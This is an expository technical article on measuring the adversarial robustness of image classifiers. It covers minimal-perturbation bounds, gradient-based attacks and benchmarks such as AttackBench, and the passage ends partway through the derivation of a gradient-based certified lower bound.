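# Measuring adversarial robustness with and without attacks: upper bounds and attack-independent indices

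## The smallest perturbation that changes a prediction

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep its prediction when someone alters the input slightly. Neural networks that classify ordinary photographs very accurately can still lack this ability, and a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to this in deep networks in 2013, and researchers have been trying to measure robustness ever since. The most direct measure is the smallest distance the input has to move before the prediction changes. Computing that distance exactly is usually infeasible for networks of practical size. Researchers therefore run attack algorithms, which look for some change that works and so tend to overstate the distance, or they estimate the distance (or at least rank models) without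 looking for such changes.

### Scores and margins

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns one of K labels. For an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Many networks also apply the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one like probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the predicted class.

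Let c be the predicted class at the original input and j any other class. The margin of c over j is

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

where f_c and f_j are the two logits. While every margin is positive, the prediction is c. Once a margin falls below zero, some other class has overtaken it. The points where the lead changes hands form the decision boundary. Note that a margin is not a distance. If someone multiplies all the logits by ten, every margin grows tenfold and the softmax probabilities move towards 0 and 1, but the boundary stays exactly where it was.

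An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from an original and receives a different prediction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a toy case in which a classifier is vulnerable to such examples even though it makes no mistakes on its data. Each image contains either one vertical line or one horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small constant a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels labels every image correctly by using this brightness offset rather than the direction of the line. With 5 × 5 images and a = 0.01, shifting each pixel by 0.01 is enough to bring an image to the classifier's decision boundary. The line, whose pixels differ from the background by 1, looks the same.

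### Norms

Deciding which of two changes is smaller requires a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one size. Write δ for the change, so that the altered input is x₀ + δ. Two norms dominate the literature:

- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single entry, max |δᵢ|.

Some authors also use ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0, the number of entries that change. In the line-image example, the shift has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.01 × √25 = 0.05.

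The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is smaller. Take a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing all 3,072 entries by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Changing one entry from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms, so this change is smaller in ℓ2 but about 32 times as large in ℓ∞. Sizes in different norms therefore aren't directly comparable, and the usual test sizes for CIFAR-10 reflect this. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists them as 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

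### The minimal perturbation and its bounds

The minimal perturbation at an input x₀, written Δmin, is the smallest norm ‖δ‖ for which the prediction at x₀ + δ differs from the prediction at x₀. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) call it pointwise robustness in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call it the robustness radius in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. Its value depends on the classifier, the input and the norm, and can also depend on which inputs are allowed. For example, some authors require the altered image to keep its pixel values between 0 and 1, which rules out some changes and so can only raise Δmin or leave it the same.

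That definition is untargeted, meaning that any new label counts. The targeted version fixes a class t in advance and asks for the smallest change that makes the classifier predict t. Bastani and colleagues write the untargeted distance as the minimum of the targeted distances over all classes other than the original, so a targeted distance is never below the untargeted one. Checking only one target, such as the class with the second-highest score, can therefore miss a nearer boundary with a third class. Bastani and colleagues check only one target in practice to save computation.

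Since Δmin is hard to compute, most of the work goes into bounding it. An upper bound is a number known to be at least Δmin, and a single adversarial example provides one. If a change of norm 3 alters the prediction, for example, Δmin is at most 3. A certified lower bound is a number proven to be at most Δmin, which means that no smaller change can alter the prediction. This is a much stronger claim than an upper bound, because it covers every change below that size, including those nobody has tried. An estimated lower bound is meant to approximate a lower bound, but there is no proof that it is at most Δmin.

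### An example with a known answer

A two-dimensional model makes all of this concrete. It has two classes, A and B. The score of A is always 1, and the score of B is x₁²/4 + x₂². The margin of A over B is then

g(x) = 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂².

The input is x₀ = (0, 0), where the margin is 1 and the prediction is A. The boundary, where g is zero, is an ellipse that reaches 2 along the x₁ axis and 1 along the x₂ axis. The model predicts A inside the ellipse and B outside.

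In ℓ2, Δmin at x₀ is exactly 1, and the proof takes two steps. The point (0, 1) lies on the boundary at distance 1, so 1 is an upper bound. For the other direction, take any point closer to the origin than 1. There x₁²/4 + x₂² is at most x₁² + x₂², which is less than 1, so the margin is positive and the prediction is still A. Hence 1 is also a lower bound, and the two meet. (At (0, 1) itself the scores tie. Fawzi and colleagues count a tie as a changed prediction, and so does this example. With the opposite convention one would have to step over the boundary by an arbitrarily small amount, and the limiting distance would still be 1.)

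A search could also stop at a boundary point that isn't the closest one. Moving along x₁ alone reaches the boundary at (2, 0) and gives an ℓ2 upper bound of 2, twice Δmin. Moving along the diagonal reaches it at about (0.894, 0.894) and gives an upper bound of about 1.265, which is still larger than Δmin. In ℓ∞, though, the diagonal move is the smallest, with a norm of 2/√5 ≈ 0.894, compared with 1 for the move to (0, 1). So switching norms changes the direction of the minimal perturbation as well as its size.

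*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), one of the main papers on the subject, introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on Δmin from the gradients of the margins. The January 2018 version has an error in its definition of an upper bound β_U. It requires an adversarial example whose norm is *at least* β_U, but the norm should be *at most* β_U. In the ellipse, 0.1 would meet the stated condition because (0, 1) has a norm of 1, but 0.1 is far below Δmin. The same definition also states that β_U ≥ Δmin, so the intended meaning is clear.

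### Four quantities under one name

A model's reported "robustness" may mean Δmin at one input, the average of Δmin over many inputs, the share of inputs whose predictions stay the same under changes up to a fixed size, or a place in a ranking, and these measures can give conflicting results.

Suppose we add a second input, (1, 0), to the ellipse example, and A is the true class of both inputs. The nearest boundary point to (1, 0) is about (1.33, 0.75), so Δmin there is √(2/3) ≈ 0.816, and the average over the two inputs is about 0.908. A rival model that predicts A whenever x₂ lies between −0.9 and 0.9 has a Δmin of 0.9 at both inputs, so its average is 0.9. By average distance, the ellipse model is slightly more robust.

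Robust accuracy at a size ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change of norm up to ε. An input counts if the model classifies it correctly without any change and its Δmin is larger than ε. The choice of ε can determine which model ranks higher. The ellipse model scores 50% at both ε = 0.85 and ε = 0.95, while the rival model falls from 100% to 0%.

Only robust accuracy requires the original prediction to be correct. Δmin compares the model's predictions only with each other, so a model that returns the same label for every input has no adversarial examples, even though it is useless. Anyone who reports an average Δmin has to say whether they include misclassified inputs, exclude them or count their Δmin as zero.

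Plotting robust accuracy against every ε gives what Scionis and colleagues call the robustness–perturbation curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed using such curves in place of results at a single threshold. If misclassified inputs count as having distance zero, the area under the curve equals the average Δmin. The average therefore covers all perturbation sizes, but it doesn't show at which sizes a model is strong.

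Bastani and colleagues define adversarial frequency as the share of inputs with Δmin at most ε, and adversarial severity as the average Δmin over only those inputs. Despite the name, a smaller severity value is worse. They treat frequency as more important, since a model with low frequency is robust on most inputs, and use severity to separate models with similar frequencies. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses "adversarial severity" for the average over all inputs, with no threshold, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses.

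Rankings of real models also reverse. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares small convolutional networks that earlier researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. The paper reports error rates under ℓ∞ attacks; the table gives the corresponding robust accuracies.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
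|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and, among the four robust methods, last at 8/255. All three sizes are within the range researchers normally use for this dataset. The true accuracies may be lower, because the figures come from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples. At 8/255, adversarial training is one percentage point behind margin regularisation for several norms, so its last place means little, but the change at the top is large.

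The problem persists with newer models and stronger attacks. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, at a range of ℓ2 perturbation sizes, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places as the size changed. They propose ranking by the area under the curve instead, which removes the choice of ε but not the choice of norm. By this measure, one model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes ranked first of the 20 in ℓ∞ and sixteenth in ℓ2.

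Ranks also have no unit, so a score could put a set of models in the right order without indicating how large a change any of them can withstand. Evidence that a score ranks models well is therefore not evidence that it approximates Δmin.

### "Attack-independent" and "model-free"

Weng and colleagues objected that judging a network by the adversarial examples one algorithm finds mixes the network's robustness with the algorithm's effectiveness. Bastani and colleagues had already encountered this problem when they retrained a network on adversarial examples from an attack known as L-BFGS. The retrained network was more robust than the original when measured with L-BFGS, but not when measured with their own method, which was based on linear programming. Weng and colleagues wanted a measure closer to the automatic scores for machine translation or generated images, which don't depend on how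 the output was produced.

Computing an attack-independent index does not require a search for adversarial examples, which removes one source of error, the failure of that search. But the index is not necessarily a bound. CLEVER is an estimate of a lower bound, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of the field, reports Goodfellow's objection that the estimate fails even in theoretical settings. An index also still depends on choices such as the norm or the region around the input in which to take measurements. And it may apply to very few models. For example, Weng and colleagues point out that Hein and Andriushchenko's earlier attack-independent measure only covered networks with one hidden layer.

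"Model-free" is a separate property. A model-free method makes no assumption about the classifier's architecture, but it still needs some access to the classifier. A user may have the gradients, which are the rates at which the scores change as each input entry changes, or may see only the scores or only the final label. CLEVER applies to a wide range of neural networks, but it needs gradients, which many classifiers don't provide. A decision tree, for instance, returns the same answer throughout a region and then jumps to another at the edge.

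Δmin is model-free in the strictest sense, because its definition refers only to labels. Yang and colleagues use it for decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. But their exact method for computing it needs the classifier's full internal structure to list the regions where the predicted label is constant.

Labels alone can prove an upper bound on Δmin but not a lower bound. In the ellipse example, suppose that a user can submit points and see only the label, "A" or "B". A label of "B" at (0, 1.1) proves that Δmin is at most 1.1. Even a million "A" labels inside the unit circle would not prove a lower bound, because a small pocket of B could lie between the points tested. Ruling that out requires more information about the classifier, such as a limit on how fast its margin can change.

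## Why an attack gives only an upper bound, and how loose it can be

A successful attack gives an upper bound on Δmin, the smallest norm of any change that alters the prediction. The attack returns one such change, so the norm of that change is at least Δmin.

Running more attacks still gives only an upper bound. If five attacks return distances of 1.8, 1.4, 2.0, 1.3 and 1.6, each distance is at least Δmin. The smallest, 1.3, is the tightest bound and might equal Δmin, but we can't tell from the five distances whether it does. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares about a hundred attack implementations and calls the smallest distances that any of them found an "empirical lower bound". The term can mislead, because these distances are a lower bound only on what the attacks in the collection achieved and are still upper bounds on Δmin.

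A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial example within the distance it covered. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, contrast attacks with methods that compute certified lower bounds, which have the opposite limitation. An attack that succeeds within a distance ε proves that the model isn't robust at ε, and a lower bound above ε proves that it is. If the attack fails and the lower bound is below ε, we don't know whether the model is robust at ε.

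### Two families of attack

Cinà and colleagues divide gradient-based attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks search for the input change that most damages the prediction while keeping its norm within a limit ε set in advance. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

The best-known fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original input or a random point nearby. At each step it computes the gradient of a loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse, and moves a short way in the direction that raises the loss. If the new point is more than ε from the original, PGD projects it back. In ℓ2 this means shrinking the change to length ε, and in ℓ∞ it means clipping each entry of the change to the range from −ε to ε. After a set number of steps, PGD either has an adversarial example or doesn't. The result holds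 only for that ε, so measuring robust accuracy at five values of ε takes five runs.

AutoAttack, which most public rankings of robust models rely on, runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which rescaling the logits doesn't change. The third attack is FAB, a minimum-norm method. The fourth, Square, changes random square patches of the image and needs only the model's output scores, so it can work where gradients are useless.

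Minimum-norm attacks differ mainly in how they trade distance against success:

- DeepFool treats each margin as if it were linear around the current point, jumps to the nearest place where a linear margin would reach zero, and repeats this until the label changes. With a single margin g, the length of the jump in ℓ2 is g divided by the norm of its gradient.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c·L(δ), where L is a penalty that stays positive until the label changes. If the weight c is too small, the search slides back to the original input. If c is too large, the search pays too little attention to distance. The attack therefore tries several weights and homes in on the smallest one that works.
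- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) also uses a linear approximation, but it doesn't stop at its first success. It moves back towards the original input, crosses the boundary again and keeps the closest crossing.

A fixed-budget attack can serve as a minimum-norm attack if it is run repeatedly to find the smallest ε at which it succeeds. Cinà and colleagues do this with APGD and find it competitive with the best minimum-norm attacks. Scionis and colleagues build the search into the attack itself. Their APGD_min shrinks its radius after each success and expands it after each failure, so one run returns a distance.

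### Why a search stops short

All of these attacks evaluate the classifier only along the paths they take. The ellipse example shows several ways this can fail. The gradient of its margin, 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂², is (−x₁/2, −2x₂). The gradient is zero at the input x₀ = (0, 0), so a gradient search that starts there never moves.

The usual remedy is to start from a random nearby point. At (0.1, 0), the gradient is (−0.05, 0), so the margin falls fastest along the x₁ axis. The same is true at every later point, because x₂ stays at zero. A search in small steps therefore follows the axis to the boundary at (2, 0) and gives a distance of 2, when the true minimum is 1. Moving the start by 0.01, to (0.1, 0.01), removes nearly all of this error. From there, x₂ grows at four times the relative rate of x₁, and the same search ends near (0.32, 0.99), at a distance of about 1.04.

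The bad start at (0.1, 0) trips up each attack differently:

- PGD with ε = 1.5 stops at (1.5, 0), where the margin is still 0.4375, and fails. Yet (0, 1) is an adversarial example well inside its budget.
- DeepFool divides a margin of 0.9975 by a gradient norm of 0.05 and jumps 19.95 units, to a point about 20 times as far away as it needs to be.
- A simplified Carlini-Wagner attack, with the margin itself as the penalty, moves outwards along x₁ only if c is above 4. Moving outwards along x₂ would need only c > 1, but the search never leaves the x₁ axis, so it settles on a weight near 4 and returns 2.

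Refining the answer afterwards doesn't necessarily help. The point (2, 0) is the farthest point of the ellipse from x₀, but the boundary is vertical there. A method that replaces the boundary with its tangent line doesn't move from (2, 0), because that is already the closest point on the line to x₀.

In the ellipse model, a small step off the axis is enough for the search to escape. With other boundaries, a search can get stuck where no small step helps. Consider the earlier model that predicts A while x₂ lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Suppose its margin is 0.81 − x₂² and the input is (0, −0.1), so the lower edge is 0.8 away and the upper edge is 1.0 away. A search that starts at (0, 0.05) and moves to reduce the margin reaches the upper edge and reports 1.0, and no small move along that edge brings it closer to the input. The problem is non-convex, which here means that a point can be the best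 in its neighbourhood without being the best overall.

Neural networks have many such neighbourhoods. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes where they come from in ReLU networks, whose units pass positive values through and replace negative values with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is an affine function of its input (a linear function plus a constant). The switching points divide the input space into regions with flat sides, and finding the smallest adversarial change within any one region is a convex problem that a standard solver can handle. Solving it in every region and keeping the smallest answer would give Δmin exactly, but there are far too many regions to do this.

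The step size can also loosen the bound. A search from (0, 0.1) in the ellipse that moves 0.7 per step visits (0, 0.8) and then (0, 1.5), and it reports the second point unless it checks the points in between. Making each step proportional to the gradient is no safer, because the gradient is 20 times as large at (2, 0) as at (0.1, 0). Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top attacks in their benchmark normalise or project the gradient, which separates the length of a step from the size of the gradient. None of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size.

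Finally, the gradients themselves may be uninformative. If the ellipse model rounded its margin to +1 or −1, it would return the same labels as before and Δmin would still be 1, but the gradient would be zero almost everywhere and every gradient-based attack would fail. Researchers call this gradient masking when a model has uninformative gradients without being robust. (Attacks on decision trees need a different kind of search for the same reason.)

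### Attacking is NP-complete

A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid all this for networks in general. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a given ReLU classifier assigns a different label to some input within distance ε of a given input x is NP-complete in ℓ∞. They extend the result to every ℓp norm with p above zero and to targeted attacks.

NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. The attack problem is in NP because checking a candidate x′ only requires measuring its distance from x and running the classifier on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

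The proof uses 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT instance is a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. Marro and Lombardi show that a ReLU network can compute such a formula, so that finding an input that switches the network's output amounts to finding an assignment that satisfies the formula. A fast attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. The complementary task, proving that no adversarial example exists within ε, is coNP-complete.

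This is a worst-case result. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and Marro and Lombardi do not say how often training produces similar networks. They also point to easier special cases, such as classifiers that compare a polynomial of degree two with a threshold. The ellipse model is of this type. For these classifiers, Awasthi and colleagues (2019) gave a fast algorithm that either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. The theorem explains why nobody should expect a fast attack that is exact for every network, but how far off the usual attacks are on ordinary networks has to be measured.

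### When averaging destroys the bound

Most published figures describe a whole test set rather than one input, and the step from one to the other needs care.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If it finds no adversarial example of size up to ε for a correctly classified input, the evaluator counts that input as robust. Some of those inputs may not be robust, so the reported accuracy is at least the true one. A minimum-norm attack gives one distance per input, and the robustness–perturbation curve drawn from these distances likewise never falls below the true curve. Some authors plot error instead of accuracy, which makes the curve a lower bound. Risse and colleagues, for example, describe their curves this way.

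The average distance an attack finds is also an upper bound on the average Δmin, provided that the attack succeeds on every input. This is because each distance is at least the Δmin of its input. If the attack fails on some inputs and the evaluator leaves them out, the average may fall below the average Δmin over all inputs.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, includes a metric that does exactly this. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, define "empirical robustness" as

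ER = (1/|I|) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖,

where x′ᵢ is the altered version of input xᵢ and the sum runs over I, the set of inputs on which the attack succeeded. They describe it as equivalent to the average minimal perturbation that the attacker needs for success.

Suppose two inputs have a Δmin of 1 and 9, and the attack finds the nearest adversarial example for the first but fails on the second. Ignoring the division by ‖xᵢ‖, the metric is 1, while the mean Δmin is 5. If an improved attack also succeeds on the second input, at a distance of 9.5, the metric rises to 5.25, and the same model looks about five times as robust. Attacks tend to fail on the inputs with the most distant boundaries, so the metric will usually be too low. It can also be too high. If the original attack had found an example at a distance of 6 for the first input and still failed on the second, the metric would have been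 6. The metric is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mean Δmin.

Dividing by the norm of the input also makes the score depend on the brightness of the images. A change of size 1 counts as 0.1 for an image with norm 10 and as 0.05 for one with norm 20. For the ellipse input (0, 0), the formula divides by zero.

One simple way to keep the bound valid when an attack fails on some inputs is to record each failure as an infinite distance and report the median. This median can't be lower than the median Δmin, and it stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs. Another way is to find a finite distance for every input. Croce and colleagues do this by starting their attack from training images that the model assigns to other classes. They take the closest such image for each of several classes, then use binary search along the straight line to the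 original to find a point just past a boundary. The distance to that point is a valid upper bound even if the rest of the attack doesn't find anything closer. In the ellipse example, starting from (1, 2), which the model labels B, this gives a bound of about 1.08 without using gradients.

### Two early warnings

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how badly failed attacks can mislead. It examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model. None came with a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that defeats attacks based on step-by-step optimisation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified three types of obfuscation and built attack techniques for each. The new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and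 one partially, under the conditions set in each defence's own paper.

Croce and colleagues found large errors in models with ordinary adversarial training as well, so the problem isn't limited to unusual defences. Their attack uses the linear regions described above. It solves the convex problem in one region, samples a random point near the best adversarial example so far, solves the problem in the region around that point, and continues for 400 or 500 regions per starting point. It doesn't descend a gradient, so it has no step size to tune. They compared it with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool in ℓ2, on networks for three image datasets.

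The largest gaps appeared on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The table shows robust accuracy under each attack for one network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, measured on the first 500 test images. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| ℓ2 size | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | DeepFool | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
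| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

At size 2.0, the best established attack found no successful change for more than half of the images, which made the network seem robust on them, but the true share of robust images was at most 3.2%. The median distance was below 1.5 for the linear-region attack and above 3 for DeepFool, so DeepFool's typical bound was more than twice as large as it needed to be.

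More computation helped less than one might hope. Ten thousand restarts lowered PGD's figure at size 2.0 from 81.2% to 53.6%, which was still about 50 points too high. Raising the Carlini-Wagner attack from 10,000 to 100,000 iterations lowered its figure by less than one point. An evaluator who saw the result level off might well have mistaken this for convergence to the true value.

The error also depends on the model, so an attack can rank models in the wrong order. On an MNIST network with standard training, at size 1.0, Carlini-Wagner and the linear-region attack both gave an upper bound of 47.4% on robust accuracy, and PGD with many restarts gave 47.2%. On a network trained against ℓ2 changes, at size 2.0, DeepFool gave 79.0% and the linear-region attack 68.0%. DeepFool's bound for the ℓ∞-trained network was much higher, at 91.8%, although the linear-region attack had shown that this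 network was almost completely vulnerable at that size.

The linear-region attack isn't always the strongest. On the ℓ2-trained network at size 2.5, it gave an upper bound of 41.6%, while PGD with 10,000 starts gave 36.6%. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner was slightly better on average. These comparisons only measure attacks against each other, so they can't reveal an adversarial example that every attack missed.

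### Attacks against exact distances

Marro and Lombardi removed that weakness by computing Δmin itself with MIPVerify, a solver that finds the nearest adversarial example and proves that it is the nearest. This takes so much computation that they had to limit themselves to networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the whole process still took about 45,000 core-hours. They tested nine networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10 (three architectures, each trained in three ways), using a little over 2,200 images per dataset and measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm.

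Another estimate took, for each image, the smallest distance found by seven methods that need little computation: PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, three other attacks and random noise. On average, these distances were 4.09% above the exact ones on MNIST and 2.21% above them on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop machine, the figures were 4.65% and 2.04%. On CIFAR-10, the absolute error was below 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, for more than 98% of the images.

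This is the best evidence that attacks can come close to Δmin. It differs sharply from the MNIST table above, and several differences between the experiments could explain why. Marro and Lombardi used a pool of attacks, while Croce and colleagues scored each attack separately. The norms also differ, and Croce and colleagues observed that gradient-based ℓ2 attacks do especially badly on models trained against ℓ∞ changes. The exact distances come from very small networks, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 56%. Marro and Lombardi also had to leave out the cases where the solver didn't reach a proven optimum, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. If attacks do worse on those cases, the true average error is larger. Nobody can repeat the experiment on a large modern network, because the solver wouldn't finish.

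The errors were also very regular. A straight line fitted to predict the exact distance from the pool's distance had an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the overestimate, and they note that an attack that always overestimated by 10% would be as good as an exact one for many purposes. The corrected number would probably be closer to Δmin, but it would no longer be a guaranteed upper bound. For example, if the line corrects for a 10% overestimate and the attack finds the exact distance on one image, the corrected number will be below Δmin.

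### AttackBench

For networks of practical size the only available yardstick is other attacks, and AttackBench makes this comparison systematic. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, from six software libraries and from the attacks' original authors. They ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. Every attack got at most 2,000 queries per image, where one query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The benchmark also keeps the best adversarial example that an attack comes across, since many implementations return only the last one. (The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but the runs it lists, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, come to 650.)

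The score, called optimality, compares an attack's robustness–perturbation curve with the curve of an imaginary attack that always matches the best result in the collection. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ the size at which the imaginary attack's curve reaches zero. If S and S* are the areas under the two curves up to ε₀, then

optimality = (ρε₀ − S) / (ρε₀ − S*).

Suppose a model classifies two images correctly and the smallest distances that any attack found are 1 and 3. Then ρ = 1, ε₀ = 3 and S* = 2. An attack that returns 2 and 3 has S = 2.5, so its optimality is (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 2), or 50%. Its average distance is 25% above S*, so the score isn't a percentage error. The benchmark ranks attacks by their average score over models.

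On CIFAR-10, the best attack in each norm scored 98.4% in ℓ0, 93.2% in ℓ1, 92.9% in ℓ2 and 97.6% in ℓ∞. None reached 100%, so even the best attacks missed some closer examples that another attack found. At the low end, DeepFool from the Foolbox library scored 40.6% in ℓ2.

Two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original implementation of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced this gap to the number of random starts. The original uses one and the toolbox uses five, and the extra starts used up the queries before the attack could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original scored only 36.2%, against 95.9% for the version in another library, AdvLib. Those two versions used different loss functions by default. Readers who know only that an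 evaluation used APGD therefore know rather little about how tight its bounds are.

AttackBench also reports how often each attack succeeds when there is no limit on the size of the change. The rate should be 100%, since an attack could replace the image with one from another class. One implementation of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded only about 38% of the time in ℓ2. Attack failures are rarely informative, but these reveal a fault in the attack or its setup, not anything about the model's robustness.

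### Ensembles and what AutoAttack misses

No single attack is best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues combine seven minimum-norm attacks, including APGD_min. They add random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. For every image they keep the smallest distance found, and they call the resulting curve the attack frontier.

Running every attack would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues use a greedy algorithm to select a subset that takes less. The algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step it calculates how much average optimality would rise per extra query if any one attack were given more queries, then adds the queries that give the largest rise per query. They used it to select ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries on 17 models, then tested these ensembles on 13 others. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack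 on those 13. Robust accuracy is given for the standard test sizes, and a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Norm | Ensemble's optimality at least as high | Ensemble's robust accuracy at least as low | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

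In ℓ∞, the most studied norm, AutoAttack is about as good as any attack in the pool. Its bound is looser in ℓ2, where the biggest gap was on an ImageNet model for which AutoAttack reported 20.3% robust accuracy at perturbation size 3 and the ensemble 15.5%. With 1,000 test images, AutoAttack therefore missed an adversarial example on at least 48 of them. The ensemble had more computation available than AutoAttack, which used about 2,200 queries per image, but the 4,000-query ensemble had already lowered the figure to 16.8%. The optimality comparison is a little less precise than the accuracy comparison because AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve from ten perturbation sizes.

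These gaps are far smaller than the ones from 2019, but they don't establish that attacks on large models are now nearly exact, because an optimality of 99% means only that an ensemble comes close to the best result in its own pool. Every attack in that pool follows gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients. All seven attacks could fail on such a model, and the frontier would then be far above the true value. AutoAttack has some protection against this because one of its attacks, Square, doesn't use gradients.

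The same limitation affects a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues recommend for comparing models. If model A has had the full 12,000-query evaluation and a new model B's curve already lies below A's after 4,000 queries, they argue, one can reject B, since more queries could only lower its curve further. This correctly predicts what the full ensemble would show, but it doesn't prove that B is less robust, because A's curve is also an upper bound. On a single image, the attacks might find adversarial examples at distance 5 for A and 3 for B when the true minimum distances are 1 and 2. Proving that B is worse would require an upper bound for B that lies below a certified lower bound for A.

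## A lower bound from the margin and the gradient

A limit on how fast the margin can fall gives a certified lower bound on Δmin. If the margin at the input is 6 and moving a distance of 1 can't lower it by more than 2, the prediction can't change within a distance of 3. For a differentiable classifier, the gradient provides such a limit.

### The derivation

Let g_j be the margin of the predicted class c over a rival class j. We assume for now that its gradient ∇g_j exists everywhere and is continuous. Let the ball be the set of points within a chosen radius R of the input x₀, measured in the ℓp norm, where p is 1, 2 or ∞. Let δ be any change to the input that keeps x₀ + δ inside the ball.

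Along the straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ, the margin is a function of one variable. The mean value theorem states that the slope of such a function equals its average slope at some point along the way. So there is a number s between 0 and 1 for which

g_j(x₀ + δ) = g_j(x₀) + ∇g_j(x₀ + sδ) · δ.

The last term is the change in the margin. Hölder's inequality limits its size:

|∇g_j · δ| ≤ ‖∇g_j‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

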